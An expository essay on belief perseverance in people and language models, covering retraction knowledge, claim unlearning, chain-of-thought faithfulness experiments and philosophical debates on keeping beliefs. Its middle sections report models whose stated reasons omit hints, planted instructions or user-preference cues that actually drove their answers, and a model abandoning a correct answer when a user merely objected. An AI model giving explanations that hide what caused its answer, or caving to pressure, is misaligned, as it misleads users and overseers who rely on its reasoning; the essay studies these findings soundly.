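In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly about the retractions of 161 articles from the same collection, all retracted before October 2023. He ran the models without internet access.

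| Model | Articles it identified as retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models did better than random guessing. All three identified the same 14 articles, when chance would produce an average of about 0.5. They also gave only 55 false alarms on the full texts of about 34,000 other articles. But those were ordinary journal articles, and a model might flag a famous, disputed paper without having learned what happened to it. That would explain why the models usually gave wrong detailed reasons for the retractions they correctly identified.

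### Not knowing and persisting

A model that never learned of a retraction isn't persevering when it repeats the finding. For 125 of the 161 articles (78%), none of Thelwall's three models reported a retraction, so models probably repeat many retracted claims because they never learned of the retractions.

Some of those failures may have another cause. The models often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if the question were only about that text. Thelwall suggests that a model may have stored the retraction in a form that the title and abstract don't bring up. If so, wording the question differently might help, which it couldn't if the model had never learned of the retraction.

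To find real perseverance, a researcher would pick papers that a model correctly identifies as retracted, then ask about their findings without mentioning the papers. In rough early tests similar to this, Mayne's team found cases where a model gave a retracted paper's conclusion as an answer, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about the study itself. They didn't pursue this, partly because the training data may also contain copies of the paper from before the retraction.

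It is less clear whether Negation Neglect shows belief perseverance, because the fine-tuned models were trained on the warnings and the evidence together. They learned to predict the words of the warnings, but apparently not to treat them as information about Ed Sheeran. The students in the firefighter experiment could describe their debriefing accurately. A similar test for a fine-tuned model would be to ask what its sources said about the reliability of the Sheeran story. If it answered that they called the story a fabrication, but still listed him as the Olympic champion, that would be perseverance. Otherwise, the model would be closer to a student who hadn't taken in the debriefing.

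### Changing a fact and what rests on it

A developer who discovers a false claim in a model can try to change it. A person who gives up a belief should also reconsider the conclusions they drew from it. Similarly, a model that learns that vipers are vertebrates should also accept that they have brains. Researchers have tested models for this kind of consistency since at least 2021, when *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, by Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, studied models of about 100 million parameters. The models were only partly consistent, and changing one belief often altered unrelated ones.

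The method used to change a fact in a model greatly affects how widely the model applies the change. Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning on varied documents with directly editing the parameters for particular facts. A model fine-tuned on the claim that bakers cook cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven. Changes made by direct editing mostly did not carry over to related tasks.

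Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested how models reason with true updates, using a benchmark called TRACK. A typical question asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, which a model will probably get wrong if it has the wrong prime minister. The researchers first identified the necessary facts each model lacked, then supplied them either in the context or through fine-tuning. An answer passed if it was correct and the reasoning agreed with all the facts.

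On such questions, Qwen3-8B passed 10.3% of the time without help, 77.7% with the missing facts in its context, and 10.4% after fine-tuning on them. Llama 3.2 11B improved little with either method, from 12.5% to 13.1% with the facts in its context and to 12.7% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results may be weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that hadn't absorbed the new facts would fail in the same way. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents to teach a single claim.

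Removing a claim from a model is closer to discrediting it than replacing it with another claim is. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make models forget claims from scientific papers, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims and trained the models to forget the answers to one set. If this had removed the claims themselves, the models should have done worse on the other set too. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, using OLMo-3-7B and a method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers while protecting others.

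| Questions | Before | Trained to forget set 1 | Trained to forget set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 88 | 45 | 55 |
| Set 2 | 85 | 78 | 44 |
| Claims from other papers, to be kept | 87 | 86 | 68 |
| Other details of the same papers, to be kept | 88 | 92 | 80 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly suppress answers to particular questions without removing the claim from the model. The middle column supports this conclusion, since the model lost 43 points on the questions it was trained to forget and only 6 or 7 on the others. The last column is less clear. Accuracy on set 1 fell by 33 points although the training used only set 2, but the model also lost 19 points on claims it was supposed to keep, so part of the drop was general damage.

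A different method removed far more from Llama-3-8B. After training on set 1, its accuracy fell from 85% to 33% on that set and from 76% to 13% on the other. It also fell from 65% to 51% on a standard test of general knowledge. The right target on the two sets is the score of a model that never saw the paper. That score would be above zero because the questions include multiple-choice and true-or-false items, which such a model could sometimes get right.

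## Whether a model's stated reasons produce its answer

A model that repeats a retracted paper's finding may be relying on the paper or on many other texts that agree with it. The same uncertainty arises whenever a model gives a reason for an answer. If a user refutes the reason and the answer doesn't change, the model may be showing belief perseverance, or the stated reason may never have produced the answer. In the second case, the model's explanation was wrong, and the unchanged answer doesn't show how the model handles discredited evidence.

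The share remaining has the same problem, because it is undefined if the stated reason never had an effect. Researchers therefore need to know whether a stated reason affected the model's answer before they test whether its influence persists.

Most of the tests use the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a question before answering it. Each test changes one thing and measures how often the answer changes. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the stated reason may have had no effect, but there are other possible causes.

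| What the researcher does | Other explanations for an unchanged answer |
|---|---|
| Deletes the written reasoning or cuts it short | The model can work out the answer again |
| Inserts an error into the reasoning | The model notices and repairs the error, or other steps support the answer |
| Adds a cue to the question, such as an expert's opinion | The model would have given that answer anyway |
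| Refutes the stated reason in a later message | The model has other sufficient reasons, or doesn't accept the refutation |

### Deleting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first two tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked for an answer, and compared it with the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

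The table covers four of the eight sets. The first two columns of figures give roughly the average chance that the answer changed, across all the places where the researchers could cut the text or insert the mistake.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
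| Logic problems | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning strongly affected the model's answers in algebra but had almost no effect in easy science. On the logic problems, it changed answers without improving them.

The science result doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning. The model could answer 96% of those questions without writing out any reasoning, so it could easily have worked out the same answer again. Similarly, a child who writes "7 × 8 = 56" would probably still say 56 if someone took the paper away, but she may have read the answer off the paper the first time.

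*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of unnecessary reasoning that still determined the answer. Two versions of a model solved 99% and 98% of a set of problems without any supplied reasoning. On ten problems that both could solve alone, the experimenters supplied a chain of thought that one version had written and that ended in a wrong answer. The final answer matched that wrong answer on all ten. The sample is small, and a nearly complete chain may reveal its conclusion, but a test that only deleted the reasoning would have suggested that it had no effect on the answer.

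Lanham and colleagues also found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight sets. They concluded that larger models often give less faithful reasoning, which means it less accurately represents how they reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that this conclusion came from a single family of models. The trend may also partly reflect difficulty, since more questions are easy for a larger model, and Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers to easier sums depended less on the written steps.

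At the other extreme, some tasks take so many successive steps that a model can't do them all without writing. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if someone replaces the chain of thought on such a task with text that doesn't depend on its content, any model's accuracy falls to what it could achieve without the chain, regardless of its training. A model that solves these tasks must therefore be using its written steps to reach the answer.

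### Inserting an error

In one of Lanham and colleagues' algebra questions, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written figure clearly affected the answer.

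Newer models often reach the right answer even when their written reasoning is altered. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They took problems that all nine could solve, changed the model's reasoning at one point, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue eight times. In most cases, the model still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight attempts. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with their own reasoning in between.

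When an answer didn't change here, the model had usually dealt with the error. In one case, after the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. Expressions of doubt made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning and rose sharply after an error. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning reduced them to about 8% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the errors did. So the answers depended on the written text, even though false steps rarely changed them.

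A model made to answer immediately can't first correct its reasoning in writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b this way, after estimating the point at which the model had settled on its answer. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when 20% of the text before that point was corrupted, and in 95% when 20% of the text after it was corrupted. In the later text, the model often challenged or rechecked its answer, but this had little effect on the answer.

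The checks may have had no effect on the answer, as the paper concludes, but the full derivation was also still in the context, and it may have been enough to produce the original answer despite a faulty check. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) had a similar problem when it cut the reasoning just before the step where the answer seemed to become fixed. The cut made no significant difference, possibly because the model could derive the answer again from the remaining text.

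A model's written doubts can also fail to correct a wrong answer. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined failed attempts at interactive puzzles and traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. In its reasoning, the model questioned that belief in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in 7.5%. In 19.8%, it worked out the correct solution and still failed. These figures understate how often doubt helps, because the analysis covers only failures, and attempts in which doubt led the model to the right answer would mostly have succeeded.

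Models seem to make some decisions before they write any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would use a tool. A probe is a simple formula that reads a property from a model's internal state. In some cases it could predict the decision before the model had written anything. Pushing the internal state towards the other decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision. Someone who refuted that justification would be refuting a reason that came after the decision.

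Reasoning can still be useful when there is an early signal of the answer. A model could lean towards one answer at the start and then change it in response to what it writes, as a person can check a hunch.

### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether the model mentions it as a reason for its answer. They ask the question with and without the cue. If the answer switches to the one the cue favours, the cue probably caused the switch, although some answers also vary by chance.

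*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts, such as those that included a supposed expert's answer, affected models' answers although their written reasoning never mentioned the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

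Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the earlier figures are not typical of all reasoning models. The rates also depend on the classification method, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than these rates suggest. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the visible answers. Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

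A model can also mention a cue without giving it as a reason for its answer. It might write "the user's profile suggests conservative views", discuss the question at length, and then give a conservative answer without saying that it decided to adapt it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, counted only reasoning in which the model stated an intention to tailor its answer. They tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions such as whether a county board should support resettling refugees. The user's preference appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of an email search.

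Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference in each condition. For all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the preference came from a tool, even though the text of the cue was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

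If a model's answer came from a preference in an email but its stated reasons are all about housing costs, correcting the housing figures may not change the answer, because the email is still in the context and still influences the model. Withdrawing the email would be the relevant test, but the user would have to know that it mattered.

### Reasons planted in the reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a reason in the models' chain of thought. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included an expected item, such as Albert Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave Einstein out. One version gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted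 his name, and the other gave an extreme one, that he was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards they asked the models why Einstein was missing.

| Model and planted reason | Lists that still included the item | Follow-up answers that gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
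| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The planted text strongly affected the lists, so written reasoning can influence a model's answer. But the explanations usually left out the planted text and gave another reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

The last column may understate how often the models gave the real reason. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question only when the item was missing, but they report as many follow-up answers as planted reasons, which suggests that they asked it every time. If so, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% could be as high as 63% when counting only the lists that omitted the item, though its figure for the extreme reason would still be at most 7%. Hao and colleagues interpret the omissions as concealment, partly because internal signals associated with deception were active,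 but the percentages alone show only that the explanations were wrong.

People also give reasons that did not influence them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Pointing out a flaw in the knitting they had praised would not have removed the real cause of their preference, which was position. But an invented explanation can start to influence beliefs later, as the firefighter students' explanations did after the evidence was discredited.

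### Refuting the reason afterwards

The most direct test would be to ask a model for an answer and its reason, refute the reason in a later message, and count how often the answer changes. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest evidence is about models that change an answer when their reasons for it haven't been refuted. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes an exchange in which Claude 4.5 correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet and explained that the colour came from iron oxide. The user replied that most people disagreed, and the model switched to Venus, although nobody had questioned the iron oxide explanation. This exchange was selected as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how often models do this. It does show that a changed answer is also ambiguous, because a model that drops its answer after a refutation may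 be responding only to the fact that the user objected.

A good experiment would therefore need a second group of conversations in which the user objects without giving a reason. It would also need a stated reason that is known to affect the answer, which Hao and colleagues' method could supply. Planting the plausible reason cut the share of Qwen3-235B's lists that included the expected item from 99.8% to 7.1%. A researcher could then show the model that the claim about pseudoscientific groups is false and ask for a new list. If the item returned to 50% of the lists, 54% of the reason's effect would remain, calculated as (99.8 − 50) ÷ (99.8 − 7.1). A result of 99.8% would mean no perseverance. If the list did not change, the explanation could not be that the reason had never affected it, because planting the reason was shown to cause the omission.

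### Answers that a model could refute itself

A model may also hold the fact that refutes its answer and still not use it. Yang and Jia studied this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, using chat models that answer without a long chain of thought.

The researchers started with questions that models tend to get wrong. One set asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asked for a child of a named parent. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the New York question, they separately asked it where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's answers to the separate questions contradicted it, so that the model should have been able to recognise the mistake. They also kept some right answers for comparison. Then they put each answer back into the conversation as the model's own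 and let the model continue writing.

Any immediate acknowledgement that the answer was wrong counted as a withdrawal, whether or not a better answer followed. Another model scored the responses and agreed with human judges on 77 of 80 examples.

| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn, birthplace questions | Wrong answers withdrawn, parent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
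| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

A larger model, Llama 3.1-70B, withdrew 53% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions, so even it left nearly half of them standing.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, using 2,400 examples from three other sets of questions. They treated a probe's reading as the model's momentary belief about its answer. On the new questions, these readings were poor predictors of whether an answer was right, but much better predictors of whether the model would withdraw it. Models tended to withdraw answers that the probe read as false and stand by those it read as true. Three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted withdrawal barely better than chance.

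"Belief" is an interpretation of what the probe measures. The probe could be picking up some other feature that usually accompanies right answers, such as how familiar the name is. But changing the model's internal state along the same direction changed what the model did. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1-8B on the birthplace questions. The figures for right answers are calculated from Yang and Jia's published rates.

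| Condition | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.8% | 2.8% |
| Pushed towards "false" | 92.7% | 87.0% |
| Pushed towards "true" | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned, no push | 84.5% | 23.6% |

Pushing the model's state towards "false" made it withdraw nearly all its answers, including 87% of the correct ones. The push changed whether the model treated its answer as settled, without giving it any new information about anyone's birthplace.

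The push works partly by affecting whether the model stops after its answer. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" so that the model had to continue, Llama 3.1-8B withdrew 57.4% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions. It may have gone on to write the true birthplace, which put the contradicting fact into its context. But adding "is" did not help on the parent questions. The push also changed the information about the answer that later words used through attention. When the model had to continue, copying only that change into an unmodified model reproduced most of the effect.

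Fine-tuning worked better than the push because it made the model more selective. Yang and Jia trained the model to say, after giving an answer, whether it was correct, and the original probes' readings then matched the facts more closely. But the fine-tuned model also withdrew about a quarter of its right answers, up from 3% before.

The researchers also tried the push on 188 maths problems that Llama 3.1-8B had got wrong, applying it where the first mistake appeared in the written solution. Pushing towards "false" led to the right final answer in 37.8% of cases, and pushing towards "true" did so in 17.6%. Some of the gain therefore probably came from simply disturbing the model, but the 20-point difference suggests that the model's internal assessment of a step affects whether it goes back to correct it.

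## When it is reasonable to keep a belief after its evidence falls

When Yang and Jia pushed a model towards treating its answers as false, it gave up correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Giving up an answer is therefore not good in itself, for models or for people. To judge whether someone has kept too much of a belief, we need to know how much they should have kept.

Anderson and colleagues proposed the strictest standard, which is that a belief should return to its baseline when its evidence is totally discredited, but they warned against applying it too quickly. They thought people should be wary of challenges to a theory that already has good support from several sources, and that someone who yielded to every stray piece of contrary data would often do worse than someone who kept theories that had worked.

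A person whose belief does not fall all the way back to the baseline could defend this in several ways. She may have other evidence, have forgotten what the belief rested on, have thought of a good explanation for why it would be true, or doubt the retraction.

### Other evidence for the same belief

The student with the suicide notes started out 30% sure that she had a talent for spotting fakes. Suppose she now does well on two independent tests, and each result is four times as likely if she has the talent as if she doesn't. Her odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71 and then to 6.86, a probability of 87%. If the experimenter admits that he invented one of the scores, her confidence should fall to 63%, because the other score is still valid evidence.

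The share remaining is 58% when measured from 30%, yet she has made no mistake. The right baseline is what she would believe if she had seen everything except the invented score.

This defence requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. If the second score was only a copy of the first, it added no evidence, so she should have stopped at 63% and should return to 30% when the experimenter confesses. Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether evidence is independent. Two newspapers may carry the same story because each interviewed a witness or because one copied the other.

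The students in the firefighter study probably knew other things about firefighters, from films and the news for example. But random assignment gave the two groups about the same outside knowledge on average. That knowledge can explain why students favoured risk takers before they saw any evidence, but not why the two groups still disagreed after the debriefing.

Anderson and colleagues describe a subtler version of the defence, in which the discredited evidence reminds people of real evidence they had given too little weight. A student who reads about a bold firefighter may remember a true story about one, and the debriefing does not discredit that story. They say a lasting change of belief may then be quite appropriate.

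Whether it is reasonable for her to keep the belief depends on how she came to remember the story. Suppose she knows eight true stories, four that each double the odds that risk takers do better and four that each halve them. Together they cancel out and leave her at 30%. If the booklet reminds her of three favourable stories and one unfavourable one, she will reach 63%. A student who knows the same eight stories but reads the opposite booklet, and so remembers one favourable story and three unfavourable ones, will end up at 10%. Both rely on true stories, but the booklets affected which ones they remembered. To correct for this, they would have to search their memories for stories on the other side, which is close to the remedy of explaining why the opposite might be true.

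### Forgotten reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a far more lenient standard in his 1986 book *Change in View*, partly because of the debriefing experiments. On the foundations theory, people should keep track of their reasons and give up any belief that no longer has an adequate one. Harman preferred the coherence theory, on which they may keep a belief until something counts against it. Feldman's (1989) review of the book summarises his view as requiring people to abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

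Harman pointed out that people rarely remember why they believe things. He took the debriefing experiments as further evidence that they don't keep track of which beliefs support which others, and so can't tell when new information undermines one of them. If rationality required such records, most of anyone's beliefs would be irrational, which he thought absurd. He also thought people shouldn't try to keep the records, because doing so would clutter their minds with information they don't need. His rule was that people may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to", as the computer scientist Jon Doyle quotes it in a reply to him, *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992).

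Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, named the argument that if one of two ways of revising beliefs is too hard, the other must be the rational one. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise. For example, hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, which is a good excuse for guessing but doesn't make the guess correct.

Feldman objects that Harman leaves out an obvious third possibility, that people often gain a new justification for a belief after losing the original one. Feldman no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him recently when he mentioned the governor. Those facts supported the belief when he wrote. He thinks that if he believed it would be sunny for Sunday's picnic, with no forecast and no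 such track record, the belief would be unjustified, although he could keep it under Harman's theory.

McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, argues that a track record is not enough to account for memory. He defends a form of epistemic conservatism, the view that having a belief gives a person some justification for keeping it. His main example is a man who falsely believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because his six-year-old son told him so, though he had good reason to doubt the boy. Years later he has forgotten the source, and the belief seems to him exactly like his true belief that there were three Punic Wars, whose source he has also forgotten.

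McGrath thinks the man is rational to keep both beliefs. If he dropped only his belief about Hannibal, he could give no reason for treating it differently, and nobody thinks he should drop all his historical knowledge. So a person can later be reasonable in keeping a belief they formed badly.

Evidentialists hold that people should believe whatever their present evidence supports. They could reply, as Feldman does, that the man has evidence that his memory is reliable. McGrath answers that young children can rationally hold memory beliefs before they have any beliefs about memory. He also doubts that a feeling of remembering can serve as the evidence, since many memories come without one. For example, when his wife shows him a photograph of one of their identical twins in the mountains, he knows it is Thomas because he took Thomas there. He relies on his memory of the trip, but he may have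 no feeling of remembering it.

One objection to conservatism involves a detective who knows that either Lefty or Righty committed a crime and has equally strong evidence against each. If he found the evidence against Lefty first, and already believed that Lefty did it, conservatism seems to allow him to go on believing it. That can't be right, because the order in which he found the evidence has no bearing on who did it. Defenders reply that equally good evidence for a rival belief defeats the original one. McGrath accepts that conservatism survives the strongest objections only with qualifications, which reduce it to a principle about memory and make it much less useful against general scepticism.

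In a footnote, McGrath describes the case that comes closest to discrediting. A woman learned as a child, from a family friend, that Florence Nightingale pushed for medical reforms during the Crimean War. She has forgotten who told her and has no reason to think it was him. She then learns that the friend is unreliable. McGrath thinks this gives her no reason to abandon the belief.

Calculating with probabilities gives nearly the same answer and shows when that answer fails. Suppose she would be 60% sure of the claim if she knew it came from the friend, and 95% sure if it came from anyone else. If there is a one in fifty chance that he was the source, she should now be 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 95%, or about 94%, sure. If the chance were 80%, she should be only 67% sure. So the more likely it is that the forgotten source was the discredited one, the less confident she should be. Public alarm about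 the vaccine and autism began with the paper that *The Lancet* later retracted, so someone who has forgotten where she heard of the link has good reason to suspect that it came from that paper.

The students in the debriefing experiments had not forgotten anything. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that their perseverance is irrational even on the coherence theory, because a debriefing positively undermines the belief, and Harman said that people should give up a belief when this happens.

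Harman could answer that the students believed the case studies were worthless without believing that their own reasons were. Anderson and colleagues report that students felt the discrediting was largely irrelevant to what they personally believed. If they no longer saw their belief as resting on the case studies, they did not positively believe that their reasons for it were bad. This would satisfy the letter of Harman's rule, but the rule would then excuse anyone who failed to notice an obvious connection. Godden's reading seems better for the debriefing experiments, while Harman's is more plausible for beliefs that people have held for years.

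### Whether an explanation is evidence

The students who wrote explanations might say that they had a new reason for their belief, which the debriefing had not discredited. Anderson and colleagues concede that even worthless data can lead someone to notice a causal mechanism she had overlooked, and that this may justify a lasting change of belief.

The example of the scientist with the worthless fossils supports the view that keeping a belief can be reasonable. If she has independent evidence that the region's climate was mild and that people tended to settle in such places, she has reasons to believe that people lived there even without the fossils. The fossils only led her to consider facts that she could have used already.

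The student imagined the story of the brave firefighter, so it contains no such facts. Being able to imagine it could still be slight evidence if true theories are easier to explain than false ones. Suppose people can think of a good explanation for 90% of true theories of this kind and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, which would raise a 30% belief to about 33%. The students who had read the opposite booklet explained the opposite theory just as readily, so a ratio close to 1 seems right.

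The stronger defence is that people with different information may reasonably disagree. If half the jurors in a trial heard only the prosecution and the other half heard only the defence, the two halves would form different opinions even if every juror reasoned well. Similarly, a student who has thought only of the argument for boldness might reasonably disagree with one who has thought only of the argument for caution, even though a random draw decided which argument each thought of.

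But a juror who knows she has heard only one side should allow for what the other side might say. The students in the first firefighter experiment knew from the debriefing that others had read cases suggesting the opposite, so they had reason to expect that there was a case for the other theory. They could have found it in a minute or two.

If the arguments for boldness and for caution are good, they are just as good for the students who never thought of them. Students who weighed both might well have moved far from the control group's average, and they could have been right to. But their views should not have depended on which booklet they were given. The defence can therefore justify a change common to both groups, but the share of the effect that remained in the firefighter study measures only the difference between them.

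### Doubting the retraction

A retraction may itself be false. Suppose the student is 80% sure that the experimenter is telling the truth when he says he faked her score. If he is, the probability that she has the talent is 30%. If he is lying and the score was real, it is 63%. Her probability of having the talent should therefore be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 63%, or about 37%.

In a case like this, the share of the effect that a person keeps should equal their doubt about the retraction. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the retraction is false should keep 20% of the effect. The student would be justified in stopping at 45% only if she thought there was a 45% chance that the confession was false. The firefighter students kept 57% to 71% of the effect, depending on the measure. To justify this, they would have had to think, on average, that the debriefing was more likely false than true.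 Some may have had unspoken doubts, but it is hard to believe they doubted it that much.

Doubt is a better reason to keep a belief in studies of the continued influence effect, where a character in a story takes back a claim. In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) worked out how much of their belief readers should keep in such cases. They recruited 101 people online and had them read four short news reports. For two groups, the reports contained a claim and then a retraction, from the same source in one group and from a different source in the other. A control group read neutral details in place of the claim.

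The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect the probability of which others, with a number for each link. They took most of the numbers from participants' estimates of how reliable the sources were and how likely a reliable or unreliable source was to make a mistake. The network accounts for the second speaker knowing what has already been said. This makes the second report more likely to agree with the first, so a contradiction is surprising and counts against the people involved.

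In the network, belief in the claim fell after the retraction but stayed above its starting level. The sources' estimated reliability also fell, most of all for a second source who contradicted the first. Bayes' rule therefore requires some continued influence, given what these participants believed about sources.

The participants' answers only partly fit the network's predictions. On a seven-point scale, the retraction groups agreed more than the control group with statements about the events that were in line with the claim, which is the usual effect. They also rated the sources as less reliable after a contradiction. But when the researchers asked directly how likely the claim was, the retraction groups gave lower probabilities than the control group, and lower than the network predicted. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should have kept relying on the claim but did not.

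That conclusion is less secure than the effect itself. The researchers did not ask people how likely the claim was before showing them the reports. They calculated a starting level from the control group's answers, as if that group had read one report in favour of the claim. This is hard to reconcile with the control group having read neutral details. The two measures also point in opposite directions, just as the warehouse-fire readers' inferences differed from their direct answers about the cause.

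Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, report that participants on average endorsed the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but that very few of them could carry out the update that the Bayesian network requires. So even when the average answer agrees with Bayes' rule, many people may have reached their answers in some other way.

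The network's result also depends on counting the second speaker's contradiction as evidence that he is unreliable, when sometimes it should count in his favour. A police officer who publicly takes back his own statement has usually checked it and gains nothing from the embarrassment, so his retraction may deserve more trust than the original claim. In the experiment with the coloured balls, the computer's retractions were always true, so if people believed the instructions, doubt about the retractions can't explain why they underused them.

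### A program that keeps track of reasons

Harman thought that people could not keep records of their reasons. A computer can, and the details show what the strict view demands. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that works alongside a reasoning program and determines which beliefs the reasoning program holds at any moment. A belief is "in" if the reasoning program currently holds it and "out" if it has no good reason to hold it, which is different from treating the belief as false.

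The program stores reasons as well as beliefs. Each reason has a conclusion and two lists of beliefs, an inlist and an outlist. The program must hold the conclusion if it holds every belief on the inlist and none on the outlist. If both lists are empty, the conclusion is a premise, which the program holds without further support.

Suppose it stores four of the student's beliefs.

| Belief | Recorded reasons | Before | After the confession |
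|---|---|---|---|
| Score: "I got 24 out of 25" | Premise, on the experimenter's word | In | Out |
| Talent: "I can tell real notes from fake ones" | Score | In | Out |
| Counsellor: "I would make a good counsellor" | Talent, or Friends | In | In |
| Friends: "My friends bring me their problems" | Premise | In | In |

*Counsellor* has two separate reasons, and either is enough. When the experimenter confesses, the program deletes the reason for *Score* and relabels the beliefs that depended on that reason. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a page of course notes, gives the steps for adding a reason, and deleting one works in much the same way. The program suspends the labels of *Score* and the beliefs that follow from it, *Talent* and *Counsellor*. It then looks for a valid reason to label each one "in". If it finds none, it labels the belief "out" and passes the change on to the beliefs that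 depend on it.

*Score* has no reason left, so it goes out. *Talent* rested only on *Score*, so it goes out too. *Counsellor* has lost one reason but still has *Friends*, so it stays in. The program never checked whether *Friends* was affected, because that belief did not depend on the score.

The search has to exclude circular support. Suppose the student also reasons that anyone who would make a good counsellor can probably tell real notes from fake ones, so that *Counsellor* becomes a second reason for *Talent*. Suppose too that she never had the belief about her friends. After the confession, *Talent* and *Counsellor* would each be the other's only reason, and a program that only checked whether every belief had a reason would keep both. Doyle's program requires each belief to have a chain of reasons that doesn't rely on that belief. Neither has one, so the program drops both.

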